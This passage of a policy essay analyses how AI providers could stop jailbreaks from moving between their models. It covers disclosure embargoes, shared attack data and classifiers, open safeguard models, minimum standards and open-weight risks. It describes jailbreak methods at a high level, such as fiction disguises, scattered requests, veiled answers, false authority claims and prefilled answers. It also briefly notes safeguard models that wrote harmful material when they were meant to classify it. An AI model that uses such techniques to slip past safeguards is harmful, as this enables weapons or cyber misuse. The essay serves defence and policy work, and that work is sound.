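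A more serious jailbreak would call for a longer embargo on the method. CERT/CC usually publishes sooner when a threat is especially serious, because the owners of affected computers can then protect themselves, but the public can't do much to protect itself against a jailbreak for biological weapons. The clearinghouse could still announce on a fixed date that such a jailbreak exists and which companies haven't fixed it. This would tell misusers which provider to try, but they would still have to find a working attack. For less serious jailbreaks, publishing the method after a fixed period could be worth the risk.

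### When a jailbreak counts as fixed

If an embargo ends when every provider has patched, there must be a way to test whether they have. A software patch usually corrects a particular error, so a tester can rerun the old attack and check the corrected code. Rerunning the old prompt is not enough to test a jailbreak patch, because the prompt may fail while a reworded version still works.

In a hypothetical case, a jailbreak draws useful answers to 60 of 72 harmful requests on two companies' models. The first company blocks the exact prompt within a day, while the second spends three weeks on a broader defence. Testers then try the old prompt and new versions that use the same technique.

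| | Time to patch | Old prompt succeeds | New versions succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 1 day | 1 of 72 | 50 of 72 |
| Second company | 21 days | 1 of 72 | 6 of 72 |

If the clearinghouse published only the time each company took to block the reported prompt, the first company would look far better, although its patch would hardly hinder an attacker. The statistics would reward narrow fixes. To avoid this, the clearinghouse could write its own variants of the prompt, keep them secret and count a jailbreak as fixed only when few of them work. It would also have to test harmless requests, because a company could pass the first test by blocking almost every request in the field.

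Even a good fix may not last, because a company can later replace its model or loosen a filter that annoys customers. New companies also enter the market without having received the earlier warnings. In early 2025, an old ChatGPT jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's R1. An embargo could not have prevented this, because R1 didn't exist when the jailbreak first spread. A clearinghouse could help by keeping its tests after a case closes and running them on each new model, ideally before release.

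## Sharing attack data and classifiers between providers

Providers learn of some jailbreaks from outside researchers, but they find many others themselves by searching their records and hiring testers. A provider that has just blocked a jailbreak has the prompts, the model's answers and a working defence, which are what its rivals would need. It could share only the attack data with them, or the classifier as well.

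### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of safety information with each other. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what they could exchange.

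| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks and other ways past safeguards, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or act on its own |

Providers could limit the transfer of jailbreaks by sharing information about vulnerabilities. Sharing information about attackers could also limit their migration between providers, because if a provider bans someone and warns a rival, the rival can watch for that person.

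The agreement also limits how a company may use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, creating training data to close known gaps and testing models. A company may look for vulnerabilities only in its own systems, so using a shared jailbreak to embarrass a rival would presumably violate the agreement.

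By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could be legitimate or dangerous. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, but gave no examples.

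The Forum hasn't published how many jailbreaks its members exchanged, how long they took to pass one on, or how much safer the recipients' models became. Details of the attacks have to stay secret, but an attacker would learn very little from totals and delays. The Forum could report, for example, that members had exchanged 200 jailbreaks, that 60 had also worked on a recipient's model, and that the typical recipient had blocked them within ten days. Outsiders could then judge whether the agreement speeds up patches. The 60 out of 200 would also directly measure how often attacks transfer between finished products, which laboratory experiments on open-weight models can't do.

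### Companies outside the agreement

SpaceXAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers aren't members of the Forum. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's test. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and it was still working on this in May.

Membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, mostly with public techniques. Google had belonged to the agreement for 16 months by then. A shared classifier or more spending on safeguards would probably help a company in that position more than another list of jailbreaks would.

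Existing members may also hesitate to admit companies with weak safeguards. The Forum describes sharing as an exchange in which everyone contributes, but a company that barely monitors its users will discover few jailbreaks to share. Sharing also depends heavily on trust, and each new member makes a leak more likely. Yet members would benefit the public most by helping companies with weak safeguards.

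The Forum warns that companies can share too much and overwhelm each other with reports that lack context or don't concern the recipient. The severity grades it proposed in November 2026, which Ferreira describes, could help recipients decide which reports to handle first.

### Competition law, secrets and lawsuits

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, but exchanging jailbreaks is probably one of the easier kinds of cooperation to defend, because each company still sets its own prices and decides what to sell. The legal risk would be greater if the companies agreed on which requests to refuse, or held back their models until everyone had patched.

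For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of competition-law experts whether AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful, such as a business review letter, in which the US Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. The Chamber didn't ask about attack data, but experts who think existing law can handle coordinated releases would presumably see less difficulty in exchanging jailbreaks.

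OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company needed no antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff still proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Earlier in the year, senators had sought to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Even if the companies would win in court without an exemption, a clear one could stop cautious lawyers from delaying an urgent warning.

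Sharing can also expose trade secrets. A report of a successful jailbreak shows a rival which defence failed, and a classifier's training data show roughly where the provider draws the line between safe and dangerous requests. The Forum says it has legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property, but doesn't describe them.

Lawsuits are also a concern, because a company's warning to other members could later help a victim prove that the company knew about a jailbreak. The Forum's 2026 brief warns that companies will share less if they fear lawsuits, penalties or lost business. It recommends keeping voluntary exchanges separate from compulsory incident reports, so that warning a rival doesn't automatically create a duty to inform a regulator. This separation would probably make companies more open with each other, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether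 the exchange works.

### Cooperation against model copying

The clearest public example of rivals sharing information about attackers concerns the copying of their models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that in April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to help each other detect Chinese competitors that extracted answers from their models. The companies call this extraction adversarial distillation.

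The companies have a stronger motive to cooperate against copying than against most misuse, because a copied model can take customers from the company that built the original, while a ransomware attack mainly harms people outside these companies. The April exchange therefore shows that these rivals can share information about attackers, but not that they would make the same effort to protect other people. Investigators look for groups of fake accounts in both cases, though, so the companies could use a channel for warnings about copiers to share warnings about banned criminals too.

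Lehane said that by mid-September OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety, but didn't say whether the companies were exchanging jailbreaks. The three also planned to found their own standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A group of three is easier to organise than the Forum's six, but it leaves out even more of the providers a misuser could turn to.

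### From a shared example to a defence

Suppose Google receives from Anthropic a prompt that got past Anthropic's safeguards by disguising a request as fiction. Google first tests whether the prompt works on Gemini. If it does, Google can train a classifier, as Peng and colleagues did, on imitations of the prompt and on harmless messages, including genuine fiction.

Google then has to measure both how many attacks the classifier stops and how many harmless requests it refuses. The number of harmless requests refused matters a great deal because attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its classifier catches 95% of the attacks.

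| Harmless requests refused | Attacks blocked per day | Harmless requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | About 3,800 |
| 0.05% | 95 | About 500 |

At the higher rate, the provider blocks 40 harmless requests for every attack it stops, compared with about five at the lower rate.

The experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that a company could share as little as one example of each technique. Most of the benefit came from the imitations, which the recipient can produce itself. Without imitations in the classifier's training data, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over known forms and new variants. With a thousand imitations per technique, the rate was about 1.3%. Replacing the weakest imitation-writing model with the strongest cut the rate by roughly 40%. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless messages than before.

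Peng and colleagues studied a provider defending itself, so the experiment doesn't show how well an example from one company's model protects another's. The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attacks, which is too late if a single answer can do serious harm. Sharing reduces this problem for every company except the first one attacked, because the others can train their classifiers before the attacker reaches them.

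### Fewer attacks without many more refusals

A provider can also train a classifier before it has seen any attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this. Anthropic's researchers wrote a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what a model may and may not discuss. For example, it may explain school chemistry but not how to purify a restricted chemical. A model without refusal training then wrote both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. The researchers varied these by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier to read the user's message and another to read the model's answer.

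In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded in this way and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. None of them got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the classifiers would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which is too much for practical use.

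Anthropic then trained a less strict version to guard against chemical weapons, which is the one that cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed for each answer, which might deter a smaller provider.

Sharma and colleagues improved their classifiers by training them on more data, with more kinds of disguise. A jailbreak shared by another company could therefore help even a provider with good classifiers, if the provider hasn't seen the technique before. Providers could also exchange their written rules, which each could use to generate its own training data. This would avoid passing on a working attack.

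Anthropic's later tests found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or have the model answer in veiled language that looked innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, addressed both by having one classifier read the question and answer together. This worked better but used more compute, so they added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the model's activations and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the scores from both stages.

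| System | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Serious breaches per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large, but the evidence that the final version is also harder to break is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious breach, meaning an attack that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. If the final version had been as easy to break as the older design, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one breach or none. The payments and questions also differed between some of the tests. Outside the paid contest, experts with automated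 tools found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe.

Companies could share some parts of this system more easily than others. A text classifier can work in front of any company's model. The probe, which reduces the compute the system needs, is trained on one model's activation patterns, and these differ between models. Each provider would therefore have to train its own probe, although they could all use the same training examples.

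### Safeguard models anyone can download

Several developers have released safeguard models that anyone can run, so smaller providers can use them without an invitation from the Forum. In October 2025 OpenAI released two, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, under a licence that allows commercial use. The OpenAI *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that these models classify text using a written policy supplied with it. Most classifiers learn their rules during training, but a provider can change the rules for these models by editing the policy. If a rival warned it about a new type of jailbreak, it could add a description of that type to the policy the same day.

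OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends these models for developers who don't have enough examples to train a good classifier of their own. Classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on complex risks, and the new models may be too slow or expensive to check every message, according to TechInformed. In OpenAI's own test of how accurately models apply several policies at once, the larger model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports.

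Many other open safeguard models are small and fast, but they miss a lot of attacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen of them, including one its authors built. The results for five of the models show how much harder disguised requests are to detect.

| Safeguard model | Harmful requests missed, plain | Harmful requests missed, disguised | Harmless requests blocked in the disguised set |
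|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| SingGuard-2B | 12% | 24% | 4% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 13% | 24% | 8% |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 32% | 40% | 3% |
| The authors' own model | 5% | 13% | 13% |

The paper's model misses the fewest attacks but blocks the most harmless requests. Blocking even 3% of harmless requests would be far too many for a provider with millions of ordinary users, although this test probably contains more borderline requests than normal traffic does.

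Published scores can also overstate how well these models perform. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten safeguard models and found that one scored 57.2 percentage points higher on public test questions than on new ones, possibly because it had learned the public questions during training. Two of the ten sometimes wrote the harmful material instead of classifying the request. A provider that adopts an open safeguard model therefore needs to test it on unpublished attacks.

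Another drawback of open release is that attackers can download a safeguard, test thousands of prompts against it in private, and send only the successful ones to a real product. They can also keep their copies permanently. ROOST, a non-profit that OpenAI, Google and other companies founded to build shared safety tools, praises OpenAI's models as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, but the same is true of attackers' copies. Providers can make these attacks harder by training their own copy of the model further on private examples.

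### Testing a prompt on a small model first

Providers can also use the transfer of jailbreaks between models as a warning signal. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* describes a system that gives each prompt to a very small language model before the main model sees it. The small model writes 20 draft answers, and a safeguard model checks them. The system refuses the prompt if the safeguard model judges at least four of the drafts (more than 15%) unsafe.

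The check can catch a jailbreak that works on the small model only some of the time. The small model almost never wrote anything unsafe in response to ordinary requests, so even a few unsafe drafts were suspicious. The check missed 32% fewer attacks on average than the same safeguard model did when it read only the prompt. The reduction ranged from 57% for adversarial suffixes to about 8% for another automated attack. The check was also much faster than waiting for the main model's whole answer before checking it. For one type of attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, detection took less than a second instead of 102 seconds. A classifier like Anthropic's, which reads the answer as it appears, already avoids much of that wait.

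The system handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, the same as the safeguard model alone, but it still refused one in 50. The harmless prompts were everyday writing and reasoning tasks and didn't include the difficult biology or security questions where false alarms are most common. The researchers also tested only three older target models.

Any provider could use this method, because the small models are free to download. It should work best on jailbreaks in ordinary language, which transfer well. It may fail when a prompt uses a code that only a capable model can read, since the small model would write harmless nonsense. That weakness could grow as the leading models get better at decoding.

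### Why matching works for images but not for jailbreaks

Technology companies have long blocked known images of child sexual abuse by sharing hashes, short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file. When one company identifies an illegal image, it can add the image's hash to a common list, and other companies can check each new upload against the list. Some programs calculate similar hashes for similar-looking images, so resizing a picture doesn't prevent a match.

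Matching image hashes works because the companies want to stop the image itself, and someone who changes it until nothing matches no longer has the same image. A jailbreak, however, is only a means of getting an answer, and an attacker doesn't care how it is worded. Changing one letter produces a completely different exact hash, but the model will probably respond as before.

A looser comparison helps to some extent, but it also matches more harmless messages to something on the list. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that partly relies on finding stored material similar to the incoming prompt. It detected 94% of jailbreaks aimed at one small, older model, while the best competing defence detected 72%. But it flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, a safeguard model from Meta.

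Hashes are also safer to share than jailbreaks. A company can check uploads against the list without receiving the images, and someone who steals the list can't turn the hashes back into pictures. But a company needs the jailbreak itself or close imitations to train a classifier, so the shared data would be useful to a thief.

Exact matching is better suited to finding people who move between providers. Providers could share hashes of the payment cards, phone numbers and email addresses linked to banned accounts, and another provider could check new customers against them. Phone numbers would need stronger protection, because someone who stole the list could work out many of them by hashing every possible number. The list would mainly catch amateurs, as would any comparison of account details.

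### Would a shared classifier give everyone the same blind spot?

The main objection to sharing a classifier is that a jailbreak that gets past it at one provider might get past it at every other provider that uses it. How serious this risk is depends on what the attacker wants and on whether the shared classifier replaces existing defences or adds to them.

Suppose company A has strong safeguards, B has weaker ones and C has almost none. An attacker picks a jailbreak at random and tries it on all three. Unless the companies share a classifier, their weaknesses are independent.

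| Arrangement | Works at A | Works at B | Works at C | Works somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company uses its present safeguards | 5% | 10% | 80% | 83% |
| C builds its own classifier, as good as B's | 5% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| All three rely on one shared classifier | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All three use it, and A and B also keep their own | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 10% |

Protecting C brings the greatest improvement. After that, this attacker is less likely to succeed if the providers share one blind spot than if they have three separate ones, because switching providers gives the attacker more chances when the weaknesses differ.

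However, if company A replaced its own safeguards with the shared classifier, twice as many jailbreaks would work on its model. If A has the most capable model, that could outweigh the benefit of protecting C. Attackers would also have more reason to study a classifier that guards every major product, and they could study it in private if it were free to download. These are good reasons for A and B to add the shared classifier to their own defences, as in the last row, rather than switch to it.

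Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence that adding a second classifier of a different kind helps. They trained a probe and two text-reading classifiers on examples from the same source. The text classifiers' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with the probe's. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. Companies could therefore train on the same attack data without their classifiers missing exactly the same attacks, especially if they build different kinds of classifier. These were all Anthropic's systems, so the overlap between different companies' classifiers could be larger or smaller.

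A shared classifier would also raise the same false alarms at every provider. At present, a vaccine researcher who is wrongly refused by one provider can try another. If all the providers used the same classifier, they might all refuse. Its maintainers would need a quick way to correct such mistakes, and vetted researchers would need a way to bypass it.

Companies could offer a classifier as a service instead of releasing it publicly. A small provider would send each conversation to a larger company's classifier and receive a score. The larger company could watch for people probing the classifier for weaknesses and fix each new weakness for every customer at once. The small provider would have to pay for each check, accept some delay and let a competitor read its users' conversations. A non-profit could run the service to reduce that last concern, but it would need a steady supply of new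 attack data from the companies that find the most jailbreaks.

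## Minimum standards and the models they cannot reach

Sharing attack data or classifiers helps companies that want better safeguards, but a company that would rather spend its money elsewhere can ignore what it receives. A minimum standard, or floor, is a level of protection that every provider must reach, so it mainly affects the company that would otherwise do least. If misusers can choose their provider, that company's safeguards matter most.

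Suppose four companies sell equally capable models. A skilled attacker needs 40, 30 and 20 hours to jailbreak three of them, but only one hour for the fourth. If the three careful companies share everything they know and each doubles the time needed to jailbreak its model, the attacker still needs one hour. If a rule instead forces the fourth company to raise its time to 15 hours, the attacker needs 15, even though the other three have done nothing new. If the rule is voluntary and the fourth company stays out, the rule has no effect.

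A minimum standard needs a level that companies must reach, a test of whether they have reached it, and a penalty for those that haven't. The main standards and laws so far each lack at least one of these.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Timm and colleagues compared leading models against the proposed FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" against the jailbreak techniques on the researchers' list and combinations of them. No known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks should reliably get working help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. In July 2026 FAR.AI found many jailbreaks that did so on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

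The researchers ask only whether a company has defences that its competitors already run in their products and have described in public. They don't try to say how secure a model ought to be, because attackers vary too much and a full argument that a model is safe would need detailed threat modelling and far more demanding tests. Their standard is hard to dismiss as impractical, because if two companies can stop these attacks in products on general sale, a third can't easily claim that it's impossible.

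The recommended defences include filters that recognise common codes and take the whole conversation into account. Developers should also train the model to prioritise their instructions over the user's, so that a user can't tell it to switch off its safety rules. They should test combinations of attacks too, because techniques often work better together. A program can generate millions of these combinations, and a company can train its filters on the results. The researchers conclude that such easily found weaknesses are also easy to fix.

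They are less optimistic about how quickly companies can build good safeguards. The strongest ones they tested appear to have taken more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company starting from scratch would need time to comply, even though the methods are public.

A pass proves fairly little, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, and they tested only conversations, so the test doesn't cover a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself using other software. A jailbreak that gets useful answers to 53 of the 72 requests in a field also falls below the threshold for a universal jailbreak, so a model can pass while giving dozens of dangerous answers.

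The sample size is another limit. Even if all 1,000 randomly chosen combinations fail, as many as 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations could still work.

The standard is based on existing defences, so it does little to improve the leading companies' safeguards. If an attack works against every provider, no company has a defence for the others to copy. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences develop, so the minimum requirements would rise only after the leading companies had improved.

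FAR.AI can publish the results but can't make anyone comply. A court could give the standard more force. Under the negligence rule that Varian analyses, a list of attacks that a company's rivals already block would help a court decide what counts as due care.

### Comparable reports on biological safeguards

Outsiders can't easily check whether companies meet a minimum standard when each company describes its safeguards in its own terms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations to address this.

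| | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | Report results on shared tests for each type of biological risk, along with the share of harmless requests refused |
| 2 | Report in a standard way how easily users can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do |
| 3 | Assess the safeguards of each major version of the product, not just once per model |
| 4 | Specify how safeguards must get stronger as a model gives more biological help, even within one capability tier |
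| 5 | Report how the company reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings |
| 6 | Set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more useful to science |
| 7 | Add other forms of oversight if these researchers get a model with fewer restrictions |

Companies often sell one model in several versions with different safeguards, so they need to assess each version separately. A test of Claude Fable 5, for example, reveals little about what a user could do with the less restricted Mythos 5. Someone misusing the model can also switch versions without changing provider.

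The recommendation about capability tiers addresses a gap in many companies' rules, which can allow the same safeguards for models that pose very different risks. Suppose a company has one tier for every model that helps amateurs make a known biological weapon. A model that raises an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 2% could then get the same safeguards as one that raises it from 1% to 20%.

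The seven recommendations would let outsiders compare companies, but they don't set a minimum standard. The report suggests that evaluators could next combine the results into "safeguard levels". A level might show that a product's safeguards are adequate against a lone amateur but not against a well-funded group. The levels would also cover account checks and monitoring after release, which today's tests mostly don't cover.

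Experts don't agree on the best set of defences, which makes it harder to choose the level of a minimum standard. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts biological safeguards by function but doesn't recommend an ideal combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist new attacks. This is a reason for a minimum standard to specify how hard a model must be to break and let companies choose their methods.

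### What existing laws require

Three US states, New York, California and Illinois, have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the Illinois law.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
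| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these duties requires a minimum level of robustness. A company could publish a modest plan, follow it exactly, and still sell a model that anyone can jailbreak for less than $100. An auditor can check whether the company follows its plan, but that doesn't help much if the plan promises very little. The state laws therefore have the opposite problem to FAR.AI's standard. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but not for having weaker safeguards than its rivals.

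The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a minimum standard. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, but each company defines its own risk tiers and decides what is sufficient.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much freedom this leaves. For models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, the template requires the developer to verify before release that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" can't uncover a universal jailbreak. But METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe the template's tiers or safeguards, and that companies may adopt others.

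METR's rule would set a real minimum standard if it applied to every provider, but that standard is perhaps too high. By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every model it had tested, so a strict version of the rule might have kept all the leading models off the market.

OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework covers severe risks, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, with advice from an internal safety group and, where it considers this appropriate, outside experts.

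In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that transparency laws are no longer enough. He calls for rigorous testing and audits, like those for cars, aircraft and drugs, and for the power to block or withdraw models that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Two days after Axios reported this, the US government used such a power against Anthropic itself. It suspended Fable 5, a severe penalty, without a published minimum level or a common test. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it had a known universal jailbreak.

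### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common standards themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed an organisation that would test the most powerful models before release and get most of its money from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

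The companies first wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that the White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

The body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify independent auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have made. In September its planners were still debating whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some planners doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

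FINRA can enforce its rules because US law requires most brokers to join it, and it can fine or expel them. No such law backs the AI companies' plan, and the companies haven't said what powers the new body would have. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

Membership matters even more for limiting migration. 李 reports that the planners don't expect to assess models from Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although they could later if the models became capable enough. SpaceXAI isn't a founder either. Still, a group of three could help. A standard that Google's two partners already meet would improve Gemini, one of the two weakest products in FAR.AI's test.

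At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is also voluntary. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could help companies block jailbreaks and banned users sooner. The testing promise is much weaker because a company can decide that a test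 isn't appropriate.

### Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards

Without a binding minimum standard, a careful company may lower its safeguards because a rival's are weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, permits the company to reduce the safeguards it requires against a type of risk if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities of that type and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

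Rivals' safeguards can also affect OpenAI's ordinary release decisions, because its internal safety group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a new model is ready. The framework requires an announcement when OpenAI adjusts its safeguards under the clause, but the public may not hear about a close release decision in which a rival's weak safeguards decided the outcome.

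The EU code has a similar exemption for security against theft. In METR's template, which follows the code, a company doesn't have to guard a model's parameters if a more capable open-weight model is already on the market, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

There is a good case for such clauses. If anyone can get the same help from an unguarded model, a strict filter prevents little misuse but still blocks vaccine researchers and security staff. Some of them will switch to the careless provider, which gains customers and revenue. A company that explains in advance when it would relax its safeguards also gives outsiders a standard to judge it by.

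The danger is that several companies may reason the same way. Suppose a specialist needs 40 hours to jailbreak company A's model, 30 for B's and one for C's.

| | A | B | C | Attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 hours | 30 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| A and B relax their safeguards | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| C then improves | 2 hours | 2 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |

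When A and B relax, the attacker's easiest option doesn't change, so each can say that it hasn't increased the overall risk. Both also stay more protective than C. But when C improves, the attacker needs only two hours, instead of the 20 they would have needed if A and B had kept their safeguards. C may not improve if it sees that doing so would achieve so little. A company could reduce this danger by promising to restore its safeguards within a fixed time after the rival improves.

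Another reason for caution is that a rival's unguarded model may give an attacker much less useful help than OpenAI's, even if both fall in the same capability tier. OpenAI would then increase the risk by lowering its safeguards to match.

OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so its approach to rivals may change. A binding minimum standard would make the clause mostly unnecessary among the companies it covers, because none of them could release a dangerous model without safeguards. But a developer not covered by the standard could still publish an open-weight model and give the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

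### What a floor can do about open-weight models

FAR.AI tested one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in May 2026. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every harmful request the researchers made directly. They then tried three attacks that take little skill.

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, unchanged | 15 minutes | 100% |
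| A false claim of special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbreak only slightly reduced the model's performance on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. DeepSeek would have scored perfectly under a minimum standard that tested only requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreak had circulated on social media since the release of the earlier model, V3.2, so DeepSeek had a chance to train the new model against it.

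FAR.AI ran these attacks on DeepSeek's own service, where the company can filter messages as any other provider can. A minimum standard could require DeepSeek to block the attacks there, but that wouldn't stop them from working on copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Many misusers will never run their own copy of an open-weight model, because the largest models need expensive hardware and paying a company to host them is much easier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosting companies, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. The proposal is about cybersecurity in general, but a government could add a duty to filter dangerous requests. This would make it harder for people who depend on a hosting service to misuse open-weight models. A group with money could still rent computers and run its own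 copy, or find a host in a country without the rule.

Protection for downloaded copies has to be built into the model before release. Refusal training isn't enough, because users can remove it, as Panfilov and colleagues did. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a common way to limit what language models know. Removing the refusals doesn't restore that knowledge, but a user who had the material could train it back in.

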